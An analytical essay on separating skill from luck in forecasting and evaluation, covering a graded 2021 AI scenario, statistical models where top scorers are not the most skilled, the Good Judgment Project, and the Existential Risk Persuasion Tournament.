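The share of entirely correct claims fell from 78% in the first year to 50% in the second and 44% in the third, as one would expect when forecasts reach further ahead. The grader notes that Kokotajlo aimed for a broadly realistic story more than a list of testable predictions. The results leave out 2025 and 2026, which were probably harder to predict.

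The overall success rate is 54% if the nine partly correct or ambiguous claims count as misses, 67% if each counts as half a hit, and 80% if they all count as hits. A reader who remembers those claims as hits will therefore come away with a much better impression than one who ignores them.

Some of the hits were impressively specific. The grader singled out the claims that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ computing operations and that AI companies would earn enough revenue to recover their training costs within about a year. Astral Codex Ten lists some of the misses. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat humans at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which had not happened.

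Many of Kokotajlo's claims were correct, and at least two of the misses were too cautious, so this record does not look like that of an overreactor with one lucky hit. The grading also avoids the forecaster's dilemma because it starts from what he predicted rather than from what happened, but it leaves out important events that the essay failed to mention.

Kokotajlo's skill is still hard to estimate from these results. Without a probability for each claim, nobody can calculate a squared-error score or check whether Kokotajlo was suitably confident. The claims also belong to one connected story, so someone who was right about the general pace of progress could get many of them right at once. A success rate of 54% might be excellent or mediocre, depending on how surprising the claims were in 2021. The best comparison would be with other well-informed people who had judged the same 35 claims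 at the time.

Another problem is that the essay is famous largely because it came true. Forecasts from 2021 that turned out badly have attracted less attention, so the most famous one probably benefited from some luck. Kokotajlo's next scenario, AI 2027, is a fairer test in this respect because it became well known before anyone could check most of its predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario predicted, so this time the error was in the other direction.

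## When the top performer is not the most skilled

The forecaster's dilemma comes from leaving out results, but a contest that counts every result can also put the wrong person first. The winner of the contest between 200 evaluators was probably not the most skilled, but a higher score still meant higher expected skill because everyone's scores were equally noisy. If some evaluators' scores are much noisier than others', or if luck is occasionally extreme, the winner may have lower expected skill than people who finished well behind.

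### When some scores are noisier than others

Suppose skill has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half the evaluators are steady, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other half are erratic, with noise of 3. The difference may arise only because the steady evaluators have done 36 tasks each and the erratic ones have done one, since noise of 3 on one task shrinks to 3/√36, or 0.5, in an average over 36 tasks.

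Kelley's formula works within each half. Reliability is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, for steady evaluators and 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, for erratic ones. If s is the share of people with score x who are steady, the expected skill of someone with that score is:

**expected skill = x × [0.8s + 0.1(1 − s)]**

| Score | Share who are steady | Expected skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.53 |
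| 4 | 1% | 0.43 |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 8 | practically none | 0.80 |

Within either half, a higher score means more skill, but it also makes the person more likely to be erratic. Steady evaluators' scores have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so they very rarely reach 3, while erratic evaluators' scores have a standard deviation of about 3.2 and often do. Between scores of 2 and 4, the share of steady evaluators drops almost to zero, so expected skill falls overall even though it rises within each half. Above 4, nearly everyone is erratic and expected skill rises again, but only by 0.1 per point. A person would have to score nearly 8 to match the expected skill of someone who scored 2.

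In a field of 100 erratic and 100 steady people, the best erratic score will be about 7.9 and the best steady score about 2.8. The overall winner is therefore almost certain to be erratic, with an expected skill of about 0.8. The best steady scorer will finish around 20th but has an expected skill of 2.2. To identify that person as the better hire, an employer needs to know how long each record is as well as the scores, so they can adjust each score for its reliability.

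Bigger fields favour erratic contestants even more. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by James March in which firms with different averages and variances compete for first place. As the number of firms grows, the top performer is increasingly likely to be the one with the highest variance, whatever its average. In the example, if the erratic evaluators were one point less skilled on average, their best score would still be about 6.9, and the winner's expected skill would be −0.2, slightly below the average of the steady half.

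### When success feeds on success

Evaluators can also differ in how much one success helps with the next. A red-teamer with an early find may get better access, more computing time or stronger colleagues. In 2012 Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published a model of this effect, in which players succeed or fail in each of 50 rounds. A success makes the next success more likely, and a failure makes it less likely. Every player has a fixed level of skill and a fixed degree of dependence on the previous round. "The Doctor Will See You Now" reports that in a simulation with five million players, skill was highest among those with about 40 successes and lower among those with more, including players who succeeded in all 50 rounds.

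A simplified version shows how this can happen. Let c be a player's skill and w their dependence on the previous round, both between 0 and 1. The chance of success is c in the first round, and then:

**after a success: w + (1 − w)c**

**after a failure: (1 − w)c**

An expert with c = 0.8 and w = 0 always has an 80% chance of succeeding. A mediocre but streaky player with c = 0.5 and w = 0.95 has a 97.5% chance of succeeding after a success and a 2.5% chance after a failure.

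| Result | Expert's chance | Streaky player's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 40 successes | 14% | 1.4% |
| All 50 successes | 0.0014% | 14% |

If expert and streaky players are equally common, a player with 40 successes is ten times as likely to be an expert as to be streaky, while a player with 50 is about 10,000 times as likely to be streaky. In this example, a perfect record is therefore a sign of mediocre skill.

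The reversal requires players to differ in how much one success raises their chance of another. If the expert also had a w of 0.95, they would get a perfect record 49% of the time, and a perfect record would again be evidence of skill. Liu and Tsay add that players must differ less in skill than in the strength of this feedback.

There is some evidence of this effect in pop music. Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 chart from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 averaged no better than 40th to 45th with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position for their next single. But hit songs spread by word of mouth, and fashions change quickly, so red-teamers' or forecasters' results may not show such a strong effect. The next chart position is also only an indirect measure of talent.

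The least skilled of the successful people are not always at the top. *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* shows that if buyers care about both quality and past popularity, products of medium popularity may be worse than less popular ones. The example with steady and erratic evaluators has a similar dip at a score of about 4.

A better-known simulation, *Talent vs Luck* (2018), supports only the weaker claim that the richest person is rarely the most talented. As *Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions* (Sobkowicz, Frank and colleagues, 2019) describes it, everyone starts with the same capital. Lucky events double a person's capital with a probability equal to their talent, and unlucky events halve it regardless of talent. Over 100 runs, people with a talent above 0.8 finished richest only 3% of the time, partly because very few people are that talented.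 On average, people with medium-high talent still ended up richer than people with low talent, so the simulation does not show that wealth is a sign of low talent.

### When stricter selection lowers average skill

*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that survivors of many rounds of selection are not always better than survivors of a few. The paper simulates 50 firms, but the model could equally describe red-teamers on a company's list. Half the firms have a skill of 1 and half have a skill of 0. Each firm's performance is its skill plus noise that stays the same for as long as the firm exists. In every period, the worst-performing 10% leave and new firms replace them.

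The share of skilled firms kept rising over time when the noise was normally distributed. When the noise followed a *Cauchy distribution*, a bell-shaped curve that produces extreme values far more often, the share rose at first and then fell back almost to 50%.

This happens because the survivors of many periods all performed above some very high threshold. A skilled firm passes a threshold of c if its noise is above c − 1, and an unskilled firm passes if its noise is above c. We can use the probabilities of these two events to work out the share of skilled firms among those that pass.

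| Threshold | Skilled share, normal noise | Skilled share, Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 50.3% |

With normal noise, one point of skill makes a very large difference because values above 10 are far rarer than values above 9. It hardly matters with Cauchy noise, where values above 10 are nearly as common as values above 9. Statisticians call a distribution *long-tailed* if the advantage from any fixed head start disappears as values become more extreme. Denrell and colleagues prove that the skilled share returns to its starting level if and only if the noise is long-tailed.

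They also give a test for whether average skill rises or falls along the way, based on the *hazard function*:

**hazard at x = density of the noise at x / chance that the noise exceeds x**

The hazard at x measures what share of the firms with noise above x are only just above it, and so will leave next if the threshold rises slightly. Unskilled survivors leave faster than skilled ones if the hazard at c is higher than the hazard at c − 1. The hazard of normal noise always rises, so stricter selection always increases the proportion of survivors who are skilled. The hazard of Cauchy or log-normal noise eventually falls, and stricter selection then reduces that proportion.

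Denrell and colleagues list four conditions for the decline:

- The noise has a hazard that eventually falls, as long-tailed noise does.
- Skill has a limited effect on performance. An unskilled trader may have a spectacular year, but someone who usually runs 100 metres in 15 seconds will never run it in under 10 by luck.
- Luck persists. If firms get new, independent noise in every period, the share of skilled firms keeps rising even with Cauchy noise, because survivors have passed many separate tests.
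- The threshold rises because firms have to beat each other. With a fixed pass mark, average skill never falls.

Average skill can fall even when luck fades over time. In simulations where 35% of firms left in each period, it eventually fell if 90% of a firm's performance carried over to the next period, but only levelled off if 80% did.

These conditions are more plausible for red-teamers than for forecasters. A squared error is never above 1, so no single question can dominate a forecaster's total. But if a company ranks red-teamers by their lifetime bounties, one lucky find with a huge reward will count in the finder's favour every year. The company could avoid this by ranking them each year only on that year's finds.

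### A forecasting tournament that the best never win

Even without extreme luck, the best forecasters can have almost no chance of winning a tournament. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a tournament with 100 questions, ten at each true probability of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. The 300 contestants had typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. For example, if the true probability were 50%, a contestant with an error of 0.1 would answer 40% or 60% with equal chance. The contestant with the lowest total squared error won.

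In a match between two contestants, a perfect forecaster beats one with an error of 0.1 about 87% of the time. But in the full tournament, the most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won.

Aldous explains that the best few contestants give nearly identical answers and get nearly identical scores, so they effectively count as one contestant. Contestants with errors of about 0.1 score slightly worse on average, but their answers differ from one another, and by chance some of them err mostly in the direction of what actually happens. If 100 contestants each have a 13% chance of beating the perfect forecaster, about 13 of them will.

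A rough calculation shows why the winner ranks near 100th. If a contestant's answer differs from the true probability p by e, the squared error on that question changes by:

**e² − 2e × (outcome − p)**

The first term is always a cost. The second is luck, and it helps when the error points towards the outcome. For a contestant with errors of size s, the cost over 100 questions is 100s², while the luck has a standard deviation of about 8.2s. The luckiest of 100 such contestants will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, which is a gain of 20.5s. Their lead over the perfect forecaster is therefore about:

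**20.5s − 100s²**

The lead is largest, at about one point, when a contestant's error s is about 0.10. In Aldous's tournament, the contestant with that error ranks 100th in skill. Someone with an error of 0.01 can gain only about 0.2 points by luck, and someone with an error of 0.3 loses far more points than they could gain by luck.

By the same reasoning, longer tournaments should have more skilled winners. The expected score lost to forecasting errors grows in proportion to the number of questions, but the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. With 400 questions, the size of error that gives a forecaster the best chance of winning is about 0.05.

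The paradox weakens if even the best contestants are inaccurate. Aldous raised the range of errors in steps, to 0.15–0.45 in the last simulation. The more accurate contestants soon became the more likely winners, although winners still came from further down the ranking than one might expect. If everyone's error is already above 0.10, additional error reduces a contestant's chance of winning more than the added luck increases it.

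The exact form of the errors matters less. The effect was even stronger when Aldous drew errors from a continuous range. In *Analysis of the Prediction Tournament Paradox*, van der Eng (2025) tried other scoring rules, which changed the distribution of winners but did not remove the paradox. The paradox was weaker when true probabilities were near 0 or 1 and stronger when they were near 50%, which fits the calculation, because luck affects outcomes most when probabilities are near 50%.

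Aldous himself doubts that the model is realistic. It assumes that contestants have no general tendency to answer too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. He considers the second assumption the more serious problem. Real contestants mostly read the same evidence, so if it is misleading, most of them will err in the same direction. Their answers will then not scatter evenly around the truth as they do in the simulation, and the errors they share will give nobody a lead. The real effect may therefore be weaker.

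However, shared errors can create another kind of lucky winner. Aldous made half the contestants always answer too high and the other half always answer too low. Near-perfect forecasters tended to win when the outcomes were balanced, but some biased contestants won when the outcomes were unbalanced. In a tournament about AI, for example, someone who always expects fast progress could easily win in a year when progress happens to be fast.

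### Why prizes for first place reward gambling

So far, the contestants have all reported what they believe, but if only first place earns a prize, they may do better by exaggerating. Suppose every question in a tournament is a coin toss and a contestant knows it. Honest answers of 50% score exactly 25 points over 100 questions, where lower scores are better. In a field like Aldous's, the winning score would be about 23, so the honest contestant can't win. Answering 40% or 60% at random would worsen the expected score to 26 but give the contestant about a 0.2% chance of reaching 23.

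Lichtendahl and Winkler first showed in 2007 that forecasters who want to win should report more extreme probabilities than they believe, according to *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024). Witkowski and colleagues later noted that forecasters may still exaggerate on some questions, no matter how many questions there are. Winners of real competitions have repeatedly exaggerated in this way.

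Monroe and colleagues give an example with one question and two forecasters. One knows that the event has a 30% chance, and the other knows nothing. The informed forecaster's best answer for winning is 0%. If the uninformed forecaster honestly says 50%, they win only when the event happens, which is 30% of the time. If they pick 0% or 100% at random, they win 40% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

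A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive. Suppose there are 50 questions, each with a true probability of 30%, and a rival always says 50%. An expert who honestly says 30% will beat the rival about 93% of the time. An expert who says 40% will have a worse average score but win about 99% of the time, because the rival now needs a much more unusual set of outcomes to come out ahead. Monroe and colleagues call this *hedging* and compare it to a leading sports team slowing the game down.

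Monroe and colleagues prove that having enough questions does not always make contestants honest, though many people had assumed it would. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probabilities and everyone else says 50%. However many questions there are, the expert has a better chance of winning by reporting probabilities halfway between the true ones and 50%. The gain must become tiny in a very long contest, because an honest expert would almost certainly win anyway.

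They also prove that two contestants will be roughly honest if each is quite uncertain about the other's answers and about the final difference in scores, and thinks their own chance of winning is between roughly 20% and 80%. The largest exaggeration on any question then shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of questions, so sixteen times as many questions would halve it. But a longer contest also makes it clearer who is better, and once the weaker contestant has no real chance of winning, the conditions no longer hold.

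The proof covers only two contestants. With more, each has to beat the best score among the others, so Monroe and colleagues expect even skilled forecasters to exaggerate. They suggest that organisers reveal less on the leaderboard, so contestants don't know whether they are far ahead or far behind. They also conjecture that, with enough questions, one of the best forecasters will still usually win, even though the forecasts are distorted.

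Similar incentives exist outside forecasting. In *Winning ways*, Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) mention hedge funds that collapsed after making risky bets to climb league tables. A bounty for the first universal jailbreak likewise favours red-teamers who try long shots. This may be what the company wants, since it needs only one success, but it makes winning weaker evidence of consistent skill. Denrell and Fang's overreacting forecasters got their extreme hits without any such incentive, so a prize for first place could make the problem worse.

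### When a huge score deserves little discount

Extreme scores can also be excellent evidence of skill. If skill is heavy-tailed (a few people are far better than everyone else) and noise is not, a huge score is much more likely to come from exceptional skill than from exceptional luck.

The table compares three cases. Normally distributed skill has a standard deviation of 1 and normally distributed noise has a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the contest of 200. In the heavy-tailed cases, doubling an extreme value cuts the number of people who exceed it to a quarter.

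| Skill | Noise | Expected skill at score 10 | Expected skill at score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Heavy-tailed | Normal | 9.3 | 19.7 |
| Normal | Heavy-tailed | 0.3 | 0.15 |

When skill is heavy-tailed, expected skill is only 0.7 points below a score of 10 and 0.3 points below a score of 20. The gap shrinks because nearby levels of skill are almost equally common at the extremes, so a high score is almost as likely to come from higher skill and bad luck as from lower skill and good luck. When noise is heavy-tailed, nearly all of a score this high is luck, and a score of 20 is even weaker evidence of skill than a score of 10.

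If skill and noise are equally heavy-tailed, a score of 10 probably comes from either great skill or great luck rather than a moderate amount of both. A skill estimate of 5 for people with that score may then be right on average but wrong for almost all of them. In simulations by Denrell and colleagues where both skill and noise had long tails, stricter selection raised the average skill of those selected.

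Luck can hardly produce an extraordinary result in sprinting, and it can't put an ordinary runner in an Olympic final. Sobkowicz and colleagues compared 100-metre results with a computer model and found that luck made a small but real contribution to the best sprinters' performances. But even a little luck can matter among finalists. In the 2016 Olympic final, only 0.12 seconds, or about 1%, separated first place from fourth.

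Luck may not be the main reason for some red-teaming results. In the bug-bounty records that Hata and colleagues collected, the most prolific contributors had far more bounties than a gamma–Poisson model allows. Luck is a poor explanation for dozens of separate finds by one person, although greater effort may account for some of them.

### Data that can tell the cases apart

The distribution of results alone can't show whether skill or luck has the heavy tail. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, report that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total market value. Either a few exceptional founders or a few lucky breaks could produce this result. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) makes the same point with two imaginary worlds that have identical distributions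 of success. People with equal skill have nearly equal success in the "skill world", while in the "luck world" their success varies almost as much as it does in the whole population.

Nobody can observe skill directly, so the best substitute is a second test with new tasks. An organiser can group evaluators by their first score and plot each group's average second score. If skill and noise are normally distributed and everyone's scores are equally noisy, the points will lie on a straight line with a slope equal to the reliability. If skill is heavy-tailed, the highest scorers will nearly repeat their first scores. If the noise is unequal or heavy-tailed, the line will rise and then bend down, as it does between scores of 2 and 4 in the example with steady and erratic evaluators.

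The second test must not give the first winners an advantage. mathbabe's *if you redefine performance magical things happen* (2015) describes competitions where the community votes for favoured contestants or gives them more time and resources in later rounds. Past winners will then keep winning even if they were only lucky at first. A fair second test would give everyone equal access and hide their names from the judges.

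If one success makes the next more likely, the order of the results helps to identify skill. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) examines when it is impressive to succeed after failing. In the 50-round example, the expert has an 80% chance of success after a failure, while the streaky player has only a 2.5% chance. A few successes right after failures therefore distinguish the two much better than a long run of successes does.

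Results for individual tasks also show how much each evaluator's performance varies. An organiser who keeps them, and not only the totals, can measure the distribution of luck much more easily than the distribution of skill. If 200 evaluators do 36 tasks each, the organiser has 7,200 results for estimating how often extreme luck occurs, but only 200 averages for estimating how often extreme skill does.

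## How much forecasting skill persists from one tournament to the next

Forecasters often enter one tournament after another, so comparing their results across tournaments is the second test that separates skill from luck. In the best-known multi-year tournament, people who did well one year usually did well the next, so forecasting skill is real and lasts for at least a year or two. But that finding is based on records of dozens of questions, so it gives almost no support to judging a forecaster by one correct prediction.

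### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament for five teams and a control group. Participants gave probabilities for hundreds of events, mostly geopolitical and between a month and a year away. For example, they estimated the chance that a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarises the results.

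The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. It recruited thousands of online volunteers and each year named the top 2% *superforecasters*, who worked together in elite teams the following year. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that the project chose superforecasters solely by their rank at the end of a season, which usually lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions.

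*Superforecasting*, a popular book that Kokotajlo cites, reports a correlation of 0.65 between one year's accuracy and the next year's across all forecasters. It also reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between years is 0.65, only about 27% of one year's top 2% should finish in the top 2% again. For 70% to do so, the correlation would have to be about 0.95. The project may have let people keep the superforecaster title without finishing in the top 2% again, or skill at the very top may be more unequal than a bell curve implies. But the most likely explanation is that the superforecasters had better teammates in their second year than in their first.

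### Why the superforecasters kept their lead

In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues report that superforecasters did not regress to the mean two years in a row. They give four explanations: cognitive abilities and styles, task-specific skills, motivation, and a better working environment. They conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

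By a rough calculation, forecasters in the top 2% of a bell curve average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.65, they should average 1.57 the next year, a drop of 0.85. If their lead did not shrink, something must have improved their results by about 0.85 standard deviations to make up for the lost luck. That improvement would also put about 68% of them above the previous year's cut-off, close to the reported 70%. So regression to the mean probably did happen, but a real improvement hid it.

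According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, elite teams did significantly better than every other group, and their members were more likely to share relevant news and ask each other questions. Being on an ordinary team also improved accuracy. Kokotajlo quotes a figure of 23% for teams' advantage over individuals, apparently meaning that their squared-error scores were 23% lower.

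Training probably explains less of the missing drop. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a course in probabilistic reasoning, lasting less than an hour, over all four years of the tournament. Kokotajlo reports that the course improved scores by 6% to 11%. But anyone who took it in the first year already had the benefit in their first-year score, so only new or better training could have raised their results further in the second year.

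The project's results don't show how much the teams contributed, because the project moved all of its top forecasters into elite teams. A fair test would have moved a random half and used the other half's scores to measure how far superforecasters fall back toward the average without new teammates, although the title alone might have made them work harder.

Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, conclude that training and teamwork may not improve foresight as they define it. The usual score averages a forecaster's errors from the day of their first answer, which rewards answering late. They propose scores that take account of timing and count errors more heavily as the outcome approaches, and they applied these to 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament.

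If so, more of the superforecasters' success came from ability they already had, and less from the conditions they worked under. But Schuler and colleagues recommend their preferred score partly because it gives superforecasters better results than other scores do. That argument assumes that the superforecasters are the best, which a score is partly meant to test.

An employer who hires a whole elite team can expect it to keep performing at about the level of its record. If the employer hires only one member to work alone, that person's results will probably regress toward the mean and may also suffer from the loss of the team.

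Kokotajlo suspects that the correlation of 0.65 is, if anything, too low for professional forecasters. Some of the unpaid volunteers presumably had children, fell ill or changed jobs, which would make their results less consistent than those of full-time staff. This is plausible and compatible with the point about teams, since such interruptions would lower the correlation across the whole pool, while elite teams would mainly raise the share of superforecasters who kept their title.

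### From a year's record to a single forecast

If two years of scores are equally noisy and skill doesn't change, the correlation between them equals the reliability of one year's scores, here 0.65. By Kelley's formula, someone who finishes 2 standard deviations above the mean this year can expect to finish 1.3 above it next year.

That is a mild discount, and a forecaster with such a record has about a 96% chance of being above average again. But the prediction for one person is still imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.76, so next year's result could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 below the mean to 2.8 above it.

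To work out how much a single forecast is worth, we need to know how many questions a year's record contains. The project asked about 100 a year, but people skipped many of them. Kokotajlo quotes an average of 121 questions attempted out of 199 over the first two years, or about 60 a year. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards from a record of 100 questions gives:

**reliability of one question = 0.65 / (100 − 99 × 0.65) = 0.018**

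With 60 questions instead of 100, the estimate is 0.030. Lasting skill therefore explains only 2% or 3% of the variation in forecasters' scores on a typical question. The table shows what a lead of 2 standard deviations implies about lasting skill for records of various lengths. Each range runs from the estimate based on 100 questions a year to the one based on 60.

| Questions in the record | Reliability | Expected lead over the next full year |
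|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.2–0.3 |
| 10 | 0.16–0.24 | 0.6–0.8 |
| 38 | 0.41–0.54 | 1.0–1.2 |
| 100 | 0.65–0.76 | 1.3–1.4 |

A forecaster who does exceptionally well on one question can expect to finish next year at about the 60th percentile, compared with an average of the 50th for someone picked at random. The expected lead on the next single question is only about 0.05 standard deviations. Hiring people because of one hit is therefore only slightly better than hiring at random.

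This calculation treats all questions as equally informative and luck as independent from one question to the next. If several questions depend on the same crisis, 100 questions amount to fewer than 100 separate tests. If they amounted to only 30, each test would have a reliability of about 0.06, but a hit on one question from a group would still count as only part of a test.

The calculation also assumes that skill stays the same from year to year. If people improve or decline at different rates, the correlation between years will be lower than the reliability of either year, and the true figure for one question will be somewhat higher than 0.02 or 0.03. On the other hand, anything else that persists, such as a habit of answering late, counts as skill in it.

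Finally, the estimate describes a typical question, and a famous hit is not typical. The forecaster usually disagreed with nearly everyone else, so the outcome is more informative than it would be if the forecasts had been similar. But people noticed the hit because it came true, and the table applies only to questions chosen before anyone knew the answers.

### How soon a record becomes more useful than a test

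Organisers of a new tournament have no past results, so they may use intelligence tests and questionnaires to guess who will do well. Himmelstein and colleagues examined how quickly forecasters' results become a better guide than these measures. They used both seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later IARPA tournament that also covered geopolitical questions.

| | 2018 season | 2019 season |
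|---|---|---|
| Participants | 326 volunteers | 547 paid online workers |
| Questions asked | 188 | 398 |
| Average number answered per person | 14 | 55 |
| Correlation between the season's two halves | 0.36–0.40 | 0.54–0.66 |

The correlations are given as ranges because the researchers measured accuracy in three ways. The simplest averaged each person's scores after adjusting for how hard each question was. The other two also adjusted for how close the question was to being resolved. The correlations cover half a season rather than a year, and most people answered far fewer questions than in the Good Judgment Project, so it is not surprising that most of the correlations are below 0.65.

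The 2019 figures also provide a rough check on the reliability of a single question. Participants answered about 27 questions in each half, and the correlation between halves was 0.54 on the simplest measure. That implies a reliability of about 0.04 for one question, which is higher than the Good Judgment Project estimates but still very low.

Before the 2018 season, participants spent an average of 51 minutes on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. Together with age, gender and education, the results explained 14% of the lasting differences in accuracy between volunteers. A shorter set of tests explained 11% in 2019.

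Past performance became the better predictor after only 20 questions had resolved. In 2018, however, the most predictive measure of it at that point was the number of forecasts people had made, including updates to earlier answers. Past accuracy became the best predictor only after 40 questions.

In 2019, past accuracy was the best measure of performance from the first 20 questions onwards. Himmelstein and colleagues suggest this may be because the paid workers all put in similar amounts of effort, so the number of forecasts they made was less informative.

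The threshold of 20 questions counts all those that had resolved in the tournament, whether or not a given participant had forecast them. When 20 had resolved in 2019, participants had made an average of only about nine forecasts each on them, including updates. In 2018 the average was 36, although a few very active people probably made many of those forecasts. Predicting better than the tests is also an easy standard to meet. On a stricter criterion that penalises complicated models, adding past performance did not clearly help in 2018 until 60 questions had resolved.

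Past results became much more useful with more questions. After 80 questions in 2018, a model that combined past results with the test results explained 34% to 57% of the lasting differences in accuracy, depending on how the researchers measured past accuracy. The share was highest with measures that adjusted for timing.

The researchers then tried to predict accuracy on questions they had set aside. In 2018, predictions based only on the tests and personal details had a correlation of 0.22 with actual accuracy, while predictions based on past performance had a correlation of 0.41. In 2019 the correlations were 0.21 and 0.55. Past performance was about twice as good a guide as the tests, but it left most of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

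### A one-hour test of forecasting

A more specialised test may predict accuracy much better. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour assessment that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy across many kinds of events. It measures abilities such as Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to *base rates*, meaning how often similar events have happened before. It also includes real forecasting questions, so it is partly a short forecasting record.

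The 75% refers to variation between people in overall accuracy, not to what happens in the world. The test can't predict whether someone will be right about a particular event. If the accuracy scores still contain luck, a test can explain at most the part of their variation that reflects skill, because the rest is unpredictable. For a year's scores from the Good Judgment Project, that limit would be 65%.

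A test can explain 75% of the variation in raw scores only if those scores have a reliability of at least 0.75. By the project's figures, that takes a record of roughly 100 to 160 questions, and even then the test would have to measure skill perfectly. If the 75% instead refers to differences that remain after removing noise, the test would explain about 49% of the variation in a year's scores from the project. Even so, one hour of testing would provide about as much information about skill as 100 to 160 forecasting questions, which take months to resolve.

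The top 20% of test takers forecast about as accurately as established superforecasters. Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the test, so a company that hired only from the top quarter would turn away the other third, despite their excellent records. The test seems most useful for choosing people who have no record yet, and a company could then track their accuracy.

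### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Good Judgment Project mostly asked about geopolitical events within the coming year, so its results may not carry over to AI or to more distant events. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closer to testing whether they do. From June to October 2022, it brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and a companion article.

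The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field had nearly identical scores.

Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, so expecting few surprises was a good strategy.

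Skill at geopolitical forecasting therefore gave superforecasters no measurable advantage over experts on these questions, perhaps because the experts knew the subjects well enough to make up for having less forecasting practice.

### What the olympiad gold does and doesn't settle

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition for school students. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

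The experts scored better on this question, with a squared error of 0.84 compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters, but only because a system reached gold standard, which was unlikely. If none had, both errors would have been below 0.01 and the superforecasters' would have been lower. Even if the true chance had been exactly the 8.6% that the experts forecast, the superforecasters would have scored better 91% of the time.

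The result was 3.7 times as likely under the experts' probability as under the superforecasters', so someone who had thought the two equally credible should now give the experts' figure about a 79% chance of being right. That conclusion applies to this one forecast, not to overall skill. Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage on this one would change the difference in average squared error by only about 0.003.

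The experts' advantage was not confined to the olympiad. The tournament also asked about three tests of AI models, and experts gave higher probabilities to the scores that models actually reached:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

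AI progress was faster than either group expected, so anyone who had expected faster progress in general would have done better on all four questions. The four results are therefore far from independent, and together they are little more than one observation about who had the better view of AI progress from 2022 to 2025. It would overstate the evidence to treat them as independent and conclude that the combined results were about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the other group's.

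The superforecasters, however, were closer than the experts on both questions about climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, whereas superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, whereas superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better guess about the olympiad may owe as much to a general optimism about technology as to knowledge of AI.

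### Accuracy in the short run and beliefs about the long run

The tournament's organisers also hoped to learn whose estimates of catastrophic risk to trust, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. If the most accurate forecasters had all given similar estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100, for example, that would have been some reason to take those estimates more seriously.

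Noise in the accuracy scores could hide a weak relationship but probably not a strong one. At the reliability found in the Good Judgment Project, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.2 when skill is measured with 38 questions. A study of 169 people would detect a correlation of that size about three times in four. The actual chance of detecting it is probably lower, because nearly all the participants were knowledgeable, and people of similar skill are harder to rank.

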